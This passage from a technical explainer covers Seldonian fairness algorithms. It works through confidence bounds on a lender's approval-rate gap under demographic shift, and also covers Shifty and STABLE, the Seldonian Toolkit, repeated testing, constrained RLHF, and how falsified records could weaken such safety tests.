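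This reduces the women's margin from 0.029 to 0.026 and the men's from 0.034 to 0.028. A model with a gap of 0.028 would then need about 4,400 applicants of each sex instead of 5,900. The lender has to treat the combined rate as a single estimate with its own standard error. Bounding the city and rural rates separately and adding up the margins would give a margin of about 0.035 for women, which is worse than the weighted average.

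The advantage is greater with strict bounds. A weighted approval can range from 0 to 3.5, so Hoeffding's margin grows by a factor of 3.5, from 0.023 to 0.082. But Hoeffding's inequality also holds when each record has its own range. In the combined rate, one city woman can change the result by at most 0.3/3,200 and one rural woman by at most 0.7/800. Using these ranges reduces the margin to 0.037 without assuming a normal distribution.

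*PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) uses another strict method, rejection sampling, to guarantee that a model's list of possible answers usually contains the right one after a change in its inputs. The algorithm keeps each old record with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight. The lender would keep all its rural records and about 11 per cent of its city ones, leaving about 1,140 of the 4,000 women. If the weights are right, the kept records are an ordinary sample from the new population, so the exact bounds for yes/no data apply.

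For the lender's model, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Margin for women | Upper bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average, Student's t | 0.029 | 0.161 |
| Weighted average, Hoeffding | 0.082 | 0.262 |
| Combined group rates, normal theory | 0.026 | 0.152 |
| Combined group rates, Hoeffding | 0.037 | 0.173 |
| Rejection sampling, exact bound | 0.032 | 0.163 |

These are calculations for the invented example, not experimental results. They suggest that a test with a strict guarantee need not be much harder to pass than one using the t bound, provided the lender does not apply Hoeffding's inequality directly to the weighted values. Rejection sampling depends on a random draw, which the lender must make only once.

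### When the weights are themselves estimates

Giguere and colleagues compute the weights from the proportion of each group's past records that meet ξ and each group's share of all the records that meet ξ. Because the records are finite, these proportions only estimate the true probabilities, and the bound does not account for the error in the estimates. How much this matters depends on where the estimates come from and what the constraint measures.

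In the loan example, estimating the rural share from the test file itself is harmless. If chance produces 840 rural women, their weight falls from 3.5 to 0.7/0.21 = 3.33, which cancels the effect of the extra records. The weighted average then equals the combined rate, whose true margin is 0.026, while the t formula still adds about 0.029. The test is slightly more cautious than it needs to be. (This takes the future rural share among women as known. Estimating it from the proportions of women in the two places would add very little error here.)

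Estimating the weights from the candidate part of the data removes this cancellation. If that part also contains 4,000 women, the error in the weights makes the true margin about 9 per cent wider than the t formula gives. A limit that should be wrong 1.25 per cent of the time is then wrong about 2 per cent of the time.

Constraints on rare errors can fail badly even when the weights come from the test file. Suppose the lender limits false approvals, and its file contains 160 city women and 40 rural women who would not repay. The model wrongly approves half of the city women and none of the rural ones. Every rural measurement is therefore 0 and stays 0 when multiplied by 3.5, so the heavily weighted records add no spread of their own. But the lender must also use these 200 records to estimate what fraction of future women who would not repay will be rural. If the file contains unusually many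 such rural women, the estimated rate of false approvals is too low, and the t bound does not account for this. On a normal approximation, the upper limit is too low about 9 per cent of the time instead of 1.25 per cent.

Researchers have addressed this problem for related guarantees. Si and colleagues put an exact confidence interval around each estimated probability, use the union bound to make all the intervals hold simultaneously, and carry them through the calculation to get an interval for every weight. In their experiments, the guarantee could fail when this uncertainty was ignored. Given such intervals, Park and colleagues compute the bound for the least favourable weights they contain and set aside part of the failure probability for the chance that the true weights lie outside them.

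Shifty could also allow for errors in the rural shares of past women and men. If the lender reserved a fifth of its δ for these errors, the upper bound on the gap would rise from 0.161 to about 0.20. The increase is so large because the method combines the worst case for the weights with the worst case for the approval rates, although their errors partly cancel.

The lender can also avoid estimating weights altogether. Write qₜ for the future share of group t, and 1ξ for a variable that is 1 when a record meets ξ and 0 otherwise. The deployment average is then:

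E[H′ | ξ′] = Σₜ qₜ E[H × 1ξ | T = t] / Σₜ qₜ Pr(ξ | T = t)

Every unknown on the right is an average over past applicants from one group, so the lender can bound each one and combine the bounds with the expression tree. If the bounds on the averages are strict, so is the guarantee for the new population, as long as the shares qₜ are right and nothing has changed within the groups. Each extra average widens the final bound, so the combined group rates remain the better choice for a simple approval rate. For error rates, where the composition of ξ is uncertain, the wider bound is worth having.

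## Covering a range of possible group proportions

A lender opening rural branches is unlikely to know exactly what share of its applicants will come from cities. It may only be confident that the share will lie between 30 and 90 per cent. Giguere and colleagues call this "unknown demographic shift", but according to Barrainkua and colleagues, Shifty still needs an interval for each group's proportion.

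### The worst-case test

Write qₜ for the future share of group t, and q for the full list of shares, or mix. The user gives a lowest value aₜ and a highest value bₜ for each share. The set of allowed mixes is:

Q = {q : aₜ ≤ qₜ ≤ bₜ for every t, and Σₜ qₜ = 1}

A single number describes the mix of two groups. When there are more groups, the shares must still add up to 1, which rules out some combinations of values from their intervals. For example, if suburban applicants will make up at least 20 per cent, the city share cannot exceed 80 per cent, even if its own interval runs to 90.

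Let g(θ, q) be the constraint function for model θ in a population with mix q, and let U(θ, q, D₂) be the upper bound that the reweighted test data give for that mix. The test takes the largest bound over all of Q and returns the candidate θc only if:

sup U(θc, q, D₂) ≤ 0, where the supremum runs over every q in Q

In the loan example, the gap is 0.14 times the rural share. The last column below applies the t bound to weighted records from 4,000 women and 4,000 men, again assuming that the sample rates equal the true ones.

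| City share | Women | Men | True gap | Upper bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.480 | 0.494 | 0.014 | 0.052 |
| 0.7 | 0.440 | 0.482 | 0.042 | 0.078 |
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.470 | 0.070 | 0.116 |
| 0.3 | 0.360 | 0.458 | 0.098 | 0.161 |

The largest bound is 0.161, so the model fails for the range from 0.3 to 0.9. This is correct, because its true gap exceeds the tolerance of 0.08 when the city share is below about 43 per cent. The test certifies the model only when the city share is above about 69 per cent. Between 43 and 69 per cent, the model is fair, but the lender has too little data to show it.

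### Why δ needs no further correction

Testing one model against thousands of demographic mixes does not raise the chance of error the way testing thousands of models does, because the model has to pass for every mix. In a search over models, one lucky result is enough for a model to pass.

The proof takes three steps:

1. Suppose that a model θ is unfair for at least one mix in Q, and pick one such mix, q°. The choice depends on θ, Q and the population but not on the test data.
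2. If the model passes, its bound is at most zero for every mix in Q, including q°. Then U(θ, q°, D₂) ≤ 0 < g(θ, q°), so the bound at q° is too low.
3. For a single fixed model and mix, that happens with probability at most δ. Because D₂ is independent of D₁, the same limit holds for the candidate, whatever D₁ contained.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm returns either No Solution Found or a model that is fair for every mix of group proportions in Q. Statisticians call this kind of procedure an intersection–union test.

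The limit is only as reliable as the bound at q°. The worst mix often lies at the edge of Q, where the weights are largest and the t approximation is least reliable. A lender with few rural records therefore has more reason to use a strict bound here than in the ordinary test.

### When the model changes who applies

Approving more rural applicants may attract more of them, so the future mix can depend on the model. The guarantee still holds if that mix lies in Q. The candidate is chosen using only D₁, so neither the candidate nor the mix it would bring about depends on the test data. The bound at that mix is therefore too low with probability at most δ.

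If the lender also uses the test data to decide where to open branches, the future mix depends on D₂. The argument for a single fixed mix then no longer works, since the lender may have chosen that mix because its bound happened to be low. The three-step proof still works because it covers every mix in Q at once, provided that the lender fixed Q before looking at the test data and the mix stays inside Q. This protection is lost if the lender instead tests twenty expansion plans separately, each with its own exact city share, and adopts one that passes.

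No choice of Q helps if the model changes who applies within a group, for example because well-qualified rural women hear about refusals and stop applying.

### One population at a time

Bounding the women's and men's approval rates separately over Q can overstate the largest gap between them. Over city shares from 0.3 to 0.9, no single population has a gap above 0.098. Code that bounded the rates separately would give a worst gap of 0.134, because it would subtract the women's lowest rate (0.36, at a city share of 0.3) from the men's highest (0.494, at a city share of 0.9).

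Giguere and colleagues penalise candidates using the supremum of the bound on the whole of g, so each trial mix describes one population. Their final test has the same form. This design is better than bounding each sex separately, which gives a valid but looser bound and so makes the test harder to pass. For city shares from 0.7 to 0.9, the joint calculation gives an upper bound of 0.078 and the model passes. On the same data, the separate calculation gives 0.091 and the model fails.

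An implementation that works through the expression tree one leaf at a time could easily take the maximum in the wrong place. Buchner and colleagues found that some settings in Shifty's published code differed from those in the paper, so the formula alone is not enough to establish what a given program does. Running the program on an example like this one, where the two methods give different results, would show which one it uses.

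### Finding the largest bound

Giguere and colleagues search Q numerically with simplicial homology optimisation. The algorithm samples group proportions across Q and joins neighbouring samples into a mesh of triangles, or their equivalents in higher dimensions. It starts a local search from each point where the bound is higher than at all neighbouring points, and keeps the highest value it finds. Counting the separate peaks in the mesh with homology, a branch of topology, helps the user judge whether more sampling would reveal new ones.

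A finite search can miss a narrow peak and report a maximum that is too low. The second step of the proof then fails, because a model can pass even though its bound at q° is above zero. This error is not included in δ, which covers only the chance of an unrepresentative data sample. The error can only cause the test to pass models that should fail.

For some constraints the search is unnecessary. Suppose that women make up the same fraction of applicants in every group of T, as in the loan example. Each weight is then proportional to the group's future share, so the weighted average changes linearly with the mix. The standard deviation of the weighted values is a convex function of the mix, which means its graph never rises above a straight line between two of its points. The upper bound on the gap is therefore also convex and reaches its maximum over Q at a corner, so the lender only needs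 to check city shares of 0.3 and 0.9. The same method works for the 80 per cent rule, provided the lower limits on the approval rates are not negative.

At each corner of Q, every group's share but one is at an end of its interval, and the remaining share brings the total to 1. With k groups, Q has at most k × 2ᵏ⁻¹ corners. For ten groups, the maximum is 5,120, which a computer can check quickly.

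Checking only the ends of the range can miss unfair populations in the middle when the groups differ in composition. Suppose another lender approves 60 per cent of city applicants and 30 per cent of rural ones, with no difference between the sexes in either place. Women make up 30 per cent of its city applicants and 70 per cent of its rural ones. At a city share of 0.1 or 0.9, the overall gap between men and women is 0.048, within a tolerance of 0.08. At a city share of 0.5, the gap is 0.12, which exceeds the tolerance. Constraints on error rates can have the same problem, because the fraction of applicants who would not repay usually differs between groups.

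With two or three groups, a fine grid is a safe alternative if the user adds a margin to cover the mixes between its points. In the loan example, the bound changes by less than 0.24 for each unit of city share. On a grid with steps of 0.01, no mix is more than 0.005 from a grid point, so adding 0.0012 to the largest value on the grid covers every mix in between. The number of grid points grows too quickly for this to be practical with many groups.

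### Choosing the intervals

A wider range protects against more futures but makes No Solution Found more likely. For the loan model, the trade-off looks like this:

| Allowed city share | Largest true gap | Chance of passing with 4,000 of each sex | Applicants of each sex for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.8 | 0.028 | 93% | 1,900 |
| 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.035 | 81% | 2,500 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.042 | 56% | 3,600 |
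| 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.056 | 10% | 11,000 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.070 | 1% | 86,000 |
| 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.098 | almost none | no number is enough |

Nearly all of the increase in the largest bound comes from the lower end of the range. Raising the upper limit from 0.9 to 1 would leave the largest bound unchanged, because this model's gap shrinks as the city share grows. A lender can use the candidate data to identify which end determines the largest bound, then focus on forecasting that end accurately and allow a wide margin at the other.

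Census projections are an obvious starting point, but they count residents, while Q describes applicants. If 40 per cent of residents will be rural and they apply half as often as city residents, only 25 per cent of applicants will be rural. The lender can estimate application rates from its own records, although a new branch may well change them.

The lender can use past applicant records to find the largest change in the mix over a period as long as the model will stay in use. A model that runs for three years needs a wider interval than one replaced every quarter. Past records are little help in predicting the effect of a deliberate change of strategy, but the lender can estimate that from its plans. If it now receives 40,000 city and 10,000 rural applications a year, and expects new branches to add between 5,000 and 15,000 rural ones, the city share will fall to between 62 and 73 per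 cent. With 8,000 test records, this model cannot be certified over most of that range. A smaller first phase that added at most 7,000 rural applications would keep the city share above 70 per cent and supply new rural records for the next test.

The guarantee covers only mixes inside Q, so the total probability of deploying an unfair model is at most δ plus the probability that the true mix falls outside Q. If δ = 0.05 and Q is a projection interval with 90 per cent coverage, the total risk could be as high as 15 per cent. Using δ = 0.03 and a 98 per cent interval would bring that limit back to 5 per cent. After deployment, the lender can tell early whether the mix is drifting out of Q by counting city and rural applications as they arrive, without waiting to see who repays.

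The lender should fix Q before running the test, but it doesn't have to commit to a single range. It can write down a series of intervals, each containing the one before, and report the widest that passes. This doesn't require correcting δ either. If the reported interval contains an unfair mix, then the narrowest interval on the list that contains one must also have passed. Because the lender fixed the list in advance, the unfair mix in that narrowest interval can serve as q° in the proof above.

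### Stability without a forecast

Taturyan and colleagues (2026) offer a guarantee that covers a range of group proportions and does not require knowledge of the deployment population. They treat fairness as stability when those proportions change. If a model approves 80 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another, its overall approval rate falls from 80 to 40 per cent as the second group grows from 0 to 100 per cent of the population. This drop of 40 percentage points equals the demographic-parity gap, so a model whose overall rate stays the same at all proportions satisfies demographic parity.

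Their algorithm, STABLE, trains 30 logistic regressions on data reweighted to different compositions, then looks for a weighted average of them that minimises an upper bound on the prediction error while keeping the overall approval rate close to a chosen target across the range. The accompanying theorem limits both the gap between groups and the distance from the target for all compositions in the range at once.

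In this framework, the proportions that change are those of the fairness attribute itself. The loan example falls outside it because the lender compares women with men, while the city share is what changes. STABLE also controls the overall approval rate, which matters to a lender that can fund only a limited number of loans but is a different goal from Shifty's.

Taturyan and colleagues compared the two on American census data. They trained models on 80,000 Californians to predict income and tested them in 11 other states, where the share of white residents ranged from 68 to 95 per cent. They gave every method a fairness budget of 0.01, and ran Shifty in its unknown-shift setting. The results for demographic parity were:

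| Method | Accuracy | Gap between groups | Largest distance from target rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.751 | 0.122 | 0.032 |
| STABLE | 0.764 | 0.052 | 0.015 |
| Shifty | 0.651 | 0.006 | 0.403 |

Shifty was the only method in the comparison whose average gap stayed within the tolerance, while STABLE's was about five times the tolerance. But Shifty lost ten percentage points of accuracy, and its gap was so far below the tolerance that it suggests the model gave almost everyone the same prediction, which satisfies demographic parity but is useless to a lender. The strict tolerance and Shifty's search method are more likely causes than the interval, since weighting has no effect on demographic parity when race is both the fairness attribute and the attribute that shifts.

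On two smaller data sets, Shifty returned no solution for up to five of the ten random seeds at a given budget. Taturyan and colleagues averaged only the runs in which Shifty found a model. The last column also favours STABLE, because Shifty was not required to match a target rate.

STABLE's proven guarantee is much looser than its measured results. In the census experiment, the algorithm checked the approval rate at 60 compositions between 5 and 95 per cent. With those values and a 2.5 per cent chance of error for this step, the theorem gives an allowance of about 0.6 for the gap between groups, before any sampling error. Checking more compositions would shrink this allowance without new data, but the allowance for sampling error would still exceed 0.12 even if all 80,000 records went into the estimate. By contrast, Shifty's test either certifies the tolerance that the user asked for or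 returns nothing.

Taturyan and colleagues also explain why it helps to consider only changes in group proportions. A common alternative, distributionally robust optimisation, protects against every population within a set statistical distance of the training data, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To include a city share of 0.3, the lender would need a distance of at least 0.58. If women are half the applicants, that distance would also include a population in which the model refuses every woman and treats men as before, which is only 0.26 away. The lender could learn nothing about its expansion from a worst-case bound over that set. Q excludes such populations by assuming that the distribution within each group stays the same, so its usefulness depends on that assumption as much as on the intervals.

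## Running the procedure and handling a result of no solution

The Seldonian Toolkit, a set of Python programs, runs the procedure for a population that does not change. Hoag and colleagues describe three components. In the graphical interface, the user builds a constraint by dragging blocks such as "positive rate" and "men" into a formula, or starts from one of five ready-made fairness definitions. The Engine takes the data, the constraint with its δ, and a type of model, and runs the algorithm once. The Experiments Library runs it many times on data sets of different sizes, so the user can see how much data the constraint requires.

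### A run on 1,000 credit records

Seldonian ML's loan tutorial gives a complete example, training a logistic regression on the German credit records with a required disparate-impact ratio of at least 0.9 and δ = 0.05. Each person has 20 attributes, which become 59 features once every category has its own column. The Engine uses 400 records to find a candidate model and 600 to test it. The search starts from the most accurate unconstrained model and takes 1,500 steps of gradient descent, and the resulting candidate passes the test.

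The tutorial then repeats the run 750 times:

1. Draw 50 new data sets of 1,000 records from the original file, with replacement.
2. Run the algorithm on the opening part of each data set, at 15 sizes from 1 record to 1,000.
3. Score every returned model on the original file, which stands in for the population.

The library plots three results against the amount of data: the performance of the returned models, the probability of a solution (the share of runs that return a model), and the failure rate (how often a model breaks the constraint on the original file).

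The Seldonian algorithm never broke the constraint. Its loss approached that of ordinary logistic regression as the data sets neared 1,000 records, but even at that size some runs returned No Solution Found (NSF). Ordinary logistic regression and Fairlearn, Microsoft's fairness library, returned models from much less data but often broke the constraint. Fairlearn compares one group with the average for everyone instead of with the other group. Seldonian ML reran the experiment using Fairlearn's comparison and got very similar results.

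Fifty runs at each size are limited evidence, because even if the true failure rate were 5.8 per cent, 50 runs would show no failures about one time in twenty. The performance plot also somewhat overstates how well the models perform. At the largest size, the 400 candidate records cover about 330 different people, so a third of the people the tutorial uses to score a model are also in that model's training data.

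Anyone who copies the tutorial should check how the software measures the positive rate. Seldonian ML defines it as the fraction of positive predictions, but also gives the rate for a random classifier as 0.5 "for all datapoints", which suggests that the software averages predicted probabilities. With 600 test records, the difference is large. If the test used predicted labels, half the records were women's, and both sexes had the same positive rate in the sample, the t bound would certify a ratio of 0.9 only for a model that marked at least 86 per cent of applicants as bad risks. Predicted probabilities vary less than labels, so their margins of error are narrower and a more useful model can pass. However, a lender that refuses everyone above a cut-off needs a constraint on the refusal rate, not the average probability.

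### Demographic shift and the state of the software

The toolkit's documented features do not include a test for demographic shift. In 2023, Hoag and colleagues mentioned handling different training and deployment distributions as a possible future extension. The project's home page, Seldonian ML's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*, lists the subject among research papers, not among the software's functions.

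A lender that knows its future mix of applicants can work around this by using rejection sampling, as above, to reduce its data to that mix before loading it. In the loan example, this would leave about 2,300 of the 8,000 test records. A lender that knows only a range of possible mixes would still need Shifty's own code or a specially written test.

Seldonian ML's *Changelog* lists changes since the first release in September 2022. Later versions added decision trees and random forests, with a search that adjusts the probabilities at the leaves. The developers also fixed a bug that, in some edge cases, used the wrong number of records to calculate the confidence interval. Such a bug can make the margin too narrow, which is a reason to record the version used.

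The Engine had reached version 0.8.11 by January 2024, according to the directory entry *Core library for Seldonian algorithms*. Under the numbering rule on PyPI's page of the same title, every version that begins with 0 is a pre-release. It is unclear how actively the developers maintained the toolkit in 2025 and 2026, so the release history is worth checking before depending on it.

### Why the algorithm returns nothing

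The Engine can return NSF at two points. If the search finds no model predicted to pass the test, the Engine stops before using the test data, and the user may change the settings and search again as often as they like. If a model fails the test, any further attempt on the same data weakens the guarantee. The Engine saves the predicted bound at every step and a flag that shows whether the search found a model predicted to pass, so the user can tell the two cases apart.

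The candidate data are enough to find the likely cause:

| Cause | What the candidate data show | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | A good model would pass with a larger test set | Collect more records, above all from the smallest group |
| A poor search | The predicted bound is still falling when the search stops, or another method finds a better model | Search for longer, change the learning rate or change the training method |
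| Too strict a tolerance | Only inaccurate models pass, however large the test set | Accept the loss of accuracy, or reconsider how large a gap is acceptable |
| Too wide a range of proportions | The model passes at the expected mix but fails at one end of the range | Improve the forecast at that end, or expand in stages |
| Conflicting constraints | Some models meet each constraint, but none meets them all | Drop or loosen one of them |

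The search uses the number of test records but not their contents, so the lender can rerun it with a hypothetical number to see whether more data would help. For a candidate with the loan model's approval rates, going from 400 to 4,000 test applicants of each sex lowers the t bound on the gap from 0.140 to 0.063, before the search doubles its margin. The tolerance is 0.08, so the lender has too little data. However, if the city share may fall as low as 30 per cent, no number of test records would be enough.

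If the search finds no solution under demographic parity, the search is at fault, because a model that approves everybody, though useless, passes on a few hundred records with either the t bound or an exact bound. Seldonian ML advises users in this position to try more iterations and other learning rates first. If that fails, it suggests running an experiment to find out whether there is too little data or the constraint is too strict. The lender should draw the data sets for that experiment from the candidate part alone, because using the whole file would let the test records influence the next attempt.

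A lender can loosen the tolerance after a failed test without invalidating the result, provided the candidate model stays the same. The test has shown, with 95 per cent confidence, that this model's gap is at most 0.140, and that remains true whatever tolerance the lender adopts afterwards. It has not shown that a gap of that size is acceptable, and the lender will find it hard to defend a standard set after seeing the result. Training a new model to suit the looser tolerance and testing it on the same records counts as another attempt.

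Returning "No Solution Found" (NSF) is fair by definition, but the method the lender then uses to approve loans may not be. Its existing method could have a wider gap than the rejected model, so the lender should measure that gap too.

### Trying again after a failed test

Suppose the lender tests ten unfair candidate models in turn, each with a 5 per cent chance of passing on fresh test data. If it keeps testing until one passes, the chance that it adopts an unfair model within those ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, even though the error probability of each test is limited to δ = 0.05.

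Reusing the same test data makes the results depend on one another. If the lender fixed all ten candidates in advance, the risk that an unfair one passes could range from 5 per cent, if they all pass on the same unlucky samples, to 50 per cent, if no two pass together. The risk can be higher still if the lender learns from each failure. Once it knows that the bound was 0.09, mostly because of rural women, it can adjust the next candidate to suit the applicants in the test data, and the number of attempts no longer limits the risk.

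One remedy is to divide δ over a planned number of attempts and have the software report only "pass" or "fail". Every report before the first pass is then "fail", so the test data cannot affect which model comes next. The ten candidates are effectively fixed in advance, and with δ = 0.005 for each, the union bound limits the total risk to 5 per cent. The t margins become about 35 per cent wider, which lowers the loan model's chance of passing with 4,000 applicants of each sex from 93 to about 65 per cent. A lender that does not know how many attempts it will need can assign δ/(j(j + 1)) to attempt j. For δ = 0.05 the shares are 0.025, 0.0083, 0.0042 and so on, and their sum never exceeds 0.05.

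*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* divides δ in this way. The algorithm takes ℓ existing policies for a robot that must work with unfamiliar partners, tests each at δ/ℓ, and returns the one with the highest estimated reward among those that pass. All ℓ bounds hold at the same time with the stated probability, so choosing the best policy that passes does not add to the risk. Luo and colleagues are stricter and test no other candidate if their first one fails, because of the multiple-comparisons problem.

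New test data remove the dependence between attempts, but the risk still accumulates. A lender that wants to limit the total risk to 5 per cent therefore has to divide δ among the attempts here as well.

If the problem was too little data, a sequential method lets the lender keep testing the same candidate as new applications arrive. The betting approach of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas allows this because the gambler's chance of ever reaching 80 pounds by luck is at most one in 80, however long the game lasts. The lender can therefore check after every record and stop when the pot is large enough. A t bound recomputed after each batch doesn't limit the chance of error across repeated checks in this way, so the lender must choose the sequential method before the first test.

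### How many of the returned models are unfair

A manager who has a model may care less about the risk per run than about the share of returned models that are unfair. In the earlier example of a thousand universities, half of the returned models were unfair, although only 5 per cent of runs returned an unfair model.

Let u be the probability that the search produces an unfair candidate, a the chance that an unfair candidate passes, and b the chance that a fair one does. Then:

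share of returned models that are unfair = ua / (ua + (1 − u)b)

The test limits only a, which is at most δ. The table sets a to its maximum of 5 per cent:

| Candidates that are unfair | Fair candidates that pass | Runs that return NSF | Returned models that are unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93% | 25% | 1% |
| 50% | 93% | 51% | 5% |
| 50% | 20% | 88% | 20% |
| 90% | 50% | 91% | 47% |
| 100% | none to test | 95% | 100% |

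The guarantee holds in every row, including the last. The rows show worst cases, because only models just over the limit pass as often as 5 per cent of the time. In the earlier example, where each of a thousand models had a gap 2 percentage points over the tolerance, a model had only a 0.4 per cent chance of passing.

Users cannot observe u, but they can estimate how often the algorithm returns a model. The share of returned models that are unfair is at most δ divided by that rate. If only a tenth of runs return a model, keeping this bound at 5 per cent requires δ = 0.005. Plotted failure rates also depend on which runs are counted. Seldonian ML's tutorial describes the failure rate as a fraction of the runs that returned a model, but elsewhere it counts "no solution found" (NSF) as safe, which adds those runs to the denominator. The second method gives a lower rate whenever both failures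 and NSF occur.

### Testing a model trained by someone else

A lender may prefer to buy a model. *Conformal Policy Control* argues that a Seldonian algorithm cannot regulate such a model. This objection depends on distinguishing certifying a model (showing that it meets a limit) from regulating it (changing its behaviour so that it does).

The safety test can certify a purchased model, since the proof holds for any candidate chosen independently of the test data. The lender could even use all its data for the test, as it has no model to train. It must make sure that the seller did not train on any of those records, and it must treat every update as a new candidate. If the lender tests twenty of the seller's models and keeps one that passes, that counts as twenty attempts.

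The claim about regulation is true only of the test, which does nothing to improve a model that fails it, whereas the paper's full method does improve the model. The method starts from a policy the user already knows is safe and limits how much more likely any action can be under the new policy than under the safe one. Data from the safe policy determine how loose that limit can be. In an experiment on designing artificial sequences that mimic biological molecules, an unregulated policy soon produced unusable sequences more than 80 per cent of the time, while the regulated policies stayed within the chosen risk.

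A lender can do something similar within the Seldonian procedure by mixing two models. Suppose the purchased model has a gap of 0.12 and the existing procedure has a gap of 0.02 in the same direction. If the lender sends a random fifth of applicants to the purchased model and the rest to the existing procedure, the overall gap is 0.04. With 4,000 applicants of each sex and matching sample rates, the t bound is about 0.075, so the mixture passes at a tolerance of 0.08. The lender must choose the fraction using the candidate data. The conformal method needs no separate data for that choice, but it applies to losses defined for single actions, so it does not directly apply to a gap between two groups.

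The two methods also give different guarantees. If the limit on harmful decisions is 8 per cent, an average-case guarantee allows half of all deployments to have a rate of 2 per cent and the other half 14 per cent. A high-probability guarantee with δ = 0.05 keeps at least 95 per cent of runs within 8 per cent but doesn't limit the rate in the rest, so the average could in principle reach 12.6 per cent. By Markov's inequality, a user with only an average-case guarantee would have to limit the average to 0.4 per cent to be sure that at most 5 per cent of deployments exceed 8 per cent.

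An average-case guarantee is usually easier to meet. When the researchers filtered false statements out of medical answers, their average-case method kept at least as many true statements as a high-probability method, and often many more. An average-case guarantee suits an organisation that deploys many models and can tolerate a bad one. A lender that uses a single model for three years has more reason to choose a high-probability guarantee. According to *Conformal Policy Control*, its method may need recalibrating if the population shifts.

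### The same test on representations and language models

Luo and colleagues apply the test to fair representation learning, in which one organisation recodes its data for others to use in their own models. They want every such model to meet a limit on the demographic-parity gap. The algorithm cannot test these models because they do not exist yet, so it bounds the mutual information between the recoded data and the sensitive attribute, which measures how much can be learned about a person's group from the data. If the mutual information is low enough, no model built from the recoded data can have a large gap.

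Limiting the gap indirectly, through mutual information, makes the test very conservative. On American census data, a gap limit of 0.2 required mutual information below about 0.0044. The resulting gaps were close to zero, but the predictions were relatively poor. For a practical version with a gap limit of 0.08, the researchers raised the mutual information threshold to 0.32. This version predicted better and exceeded the gap limit in at most 10 per cent of trials, but it no longer has the formal guarantee.

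*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the test to language models. Developers commonly train these models on human judgements of which of two answers is better. Here, one set of judgements is used to train a reward model that scores helpfulness, and another to train a cost model that scores harm. The algorithm looks for a language model with a high reward, then uses held-back prompts to compute a t bound on its average cost. If the bound is too high, the algorithm returns NSF, and the developer may go back to the base model.

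With δ = 0.1 and 1,000 training prompts, Chittepu and colleagues saw no failures in 30 trials. That is just enough to conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 10 per cent. But every candidate passed, so the trials do not show that the test can catch an unsafe model. In a second experiment, they set five successively stricter limits on cost. Their method met all five, while Safe RLHF, an earlier method without a guarantee, met only the three loosest, with a single trial at each limit.

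The guarantee covers the average score from the cost model, so some answers can still be harmful. The cost model learns only from differences between two answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score would fit the human judgements equally well. A limit of zero therefore has no fixed meaning, unlike a limit of 8 percentage points on a gap in approvals. Safe RLHF trains its cost model with extra terms that raise the scores of harmful answers and lower those of harmless ones, but Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out. They also assume that users' prompts do not change after training, and warn that harmful prompts that were rare in training may become more common.

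### False records in the test data

All these tests assume that the records are genuine. In *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Ozisik and Thomas studied how far an attacker could mislead a safety test by adding invented records to its data. They found that a single false record could cause a serious violation of the guarantee in tests that estimate a new policy's performance by reweighting records of an old one. An attacker is the worst case, but errors can also come from ordinary sources, such as their example of doctors' handwritten notes from intensive care.

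The damage an invented record can do depends on the largest weight. In reinforcement learning, a record's weight is the product of the ratios between the new and old policies' probabilities for each decision. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of ten actions, the weight is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. With 1,000 genuine records, performance measured from 0 to 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula Ozisik and Thomas derive for a Hoeffding bound shows that one invented record could raise the estimate by as much as 1.04, which is more than the whole scale.

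The loan test is harder to fool because its largest weight is 3.5. The model fails after the expansion to a city share of 30 per cent, with a bound of 0.161 on the gap. To lower the bound to 0.08, an attacker would need to add records for about 110 invented rural women whom the model approves. That is still less than 3 per cent of the women's records, and careless data entry could produce as many errors.

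Ozisik and Thomas propose an algorithm that caps the weights, using a limit supplied by the user on how many records could be false. Because a cap can only reduce the estimate, it is safe when the test needs a lower bound on a benefit, but it could underestimate the harm when the test needs an upper bound on harm. A lender could instead add an allowance to the bound. If up to 50 of its 4,000 records for women might be wrong, each could shift the weighted average by at most 3.5/4,000, so with Hoeffding's inequality and fixed weights the allowance is 0.044, more than half of the tolerance.

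## What the experiments found with and without demographic shift

Proofs establish that a strict Seldonian algorithm's failure rate cannot exceed δ if its code is correct and its data are representative, so experiments are useful for testing what the proofs leave out. They can reveal a t bound that is too narrow, badly estimated weights, a numerical search that misses the worst mix of groups, or a programming error. They also show how often an algorithm returns a model and how accurate that model is, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

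### Predicting the grades of 43,303 students

Thomas and colleagues used nine entrance-exam scores to predict each Brazilian student's average grade over the first three semesters of university, on a scale from 0 to 4. Unfairness was the difference between the average prediction errors for women and for men, with a tolerance of 0.05 and δ = 0.05. The results were:

| Method | Size of the gap |
|---|---|
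| Linear regression | 0.28 |
| Neural network with ten hidden neurons | 0.27 |
| Random forest | 0.27 |
| Linear regression with a fairness penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.26 |
| Linear regression with a fairness penalty, λ = 1 | 0.04 |
| Quasi-Seldonian regression | 0.03 |
| Quasi-Seldonian regression with a penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Quasi-Seldonian regression with a penalty, λ = 1 | 0.01 |

The first four methods favoured men. Most grades are near the top of the scale, so a gap of 0.27 can separate applicants who would otherwise look similar. The neural network and the random forest, though more flexible, were almost as unfair as linear regression.

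These figures come from leave-one-out cross-validation, which trains a model on every student but one, predicts that student's grade, and repeats this for each student. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm returned a model all 43,303 times, but any two of the training sets differ by a single student, so it was solving nearly the same problem each time. The experiment shows that the method narrows the gap on this dataset, but it cannot show how often fresh data would lead to an unfair model, which is what δ limits.

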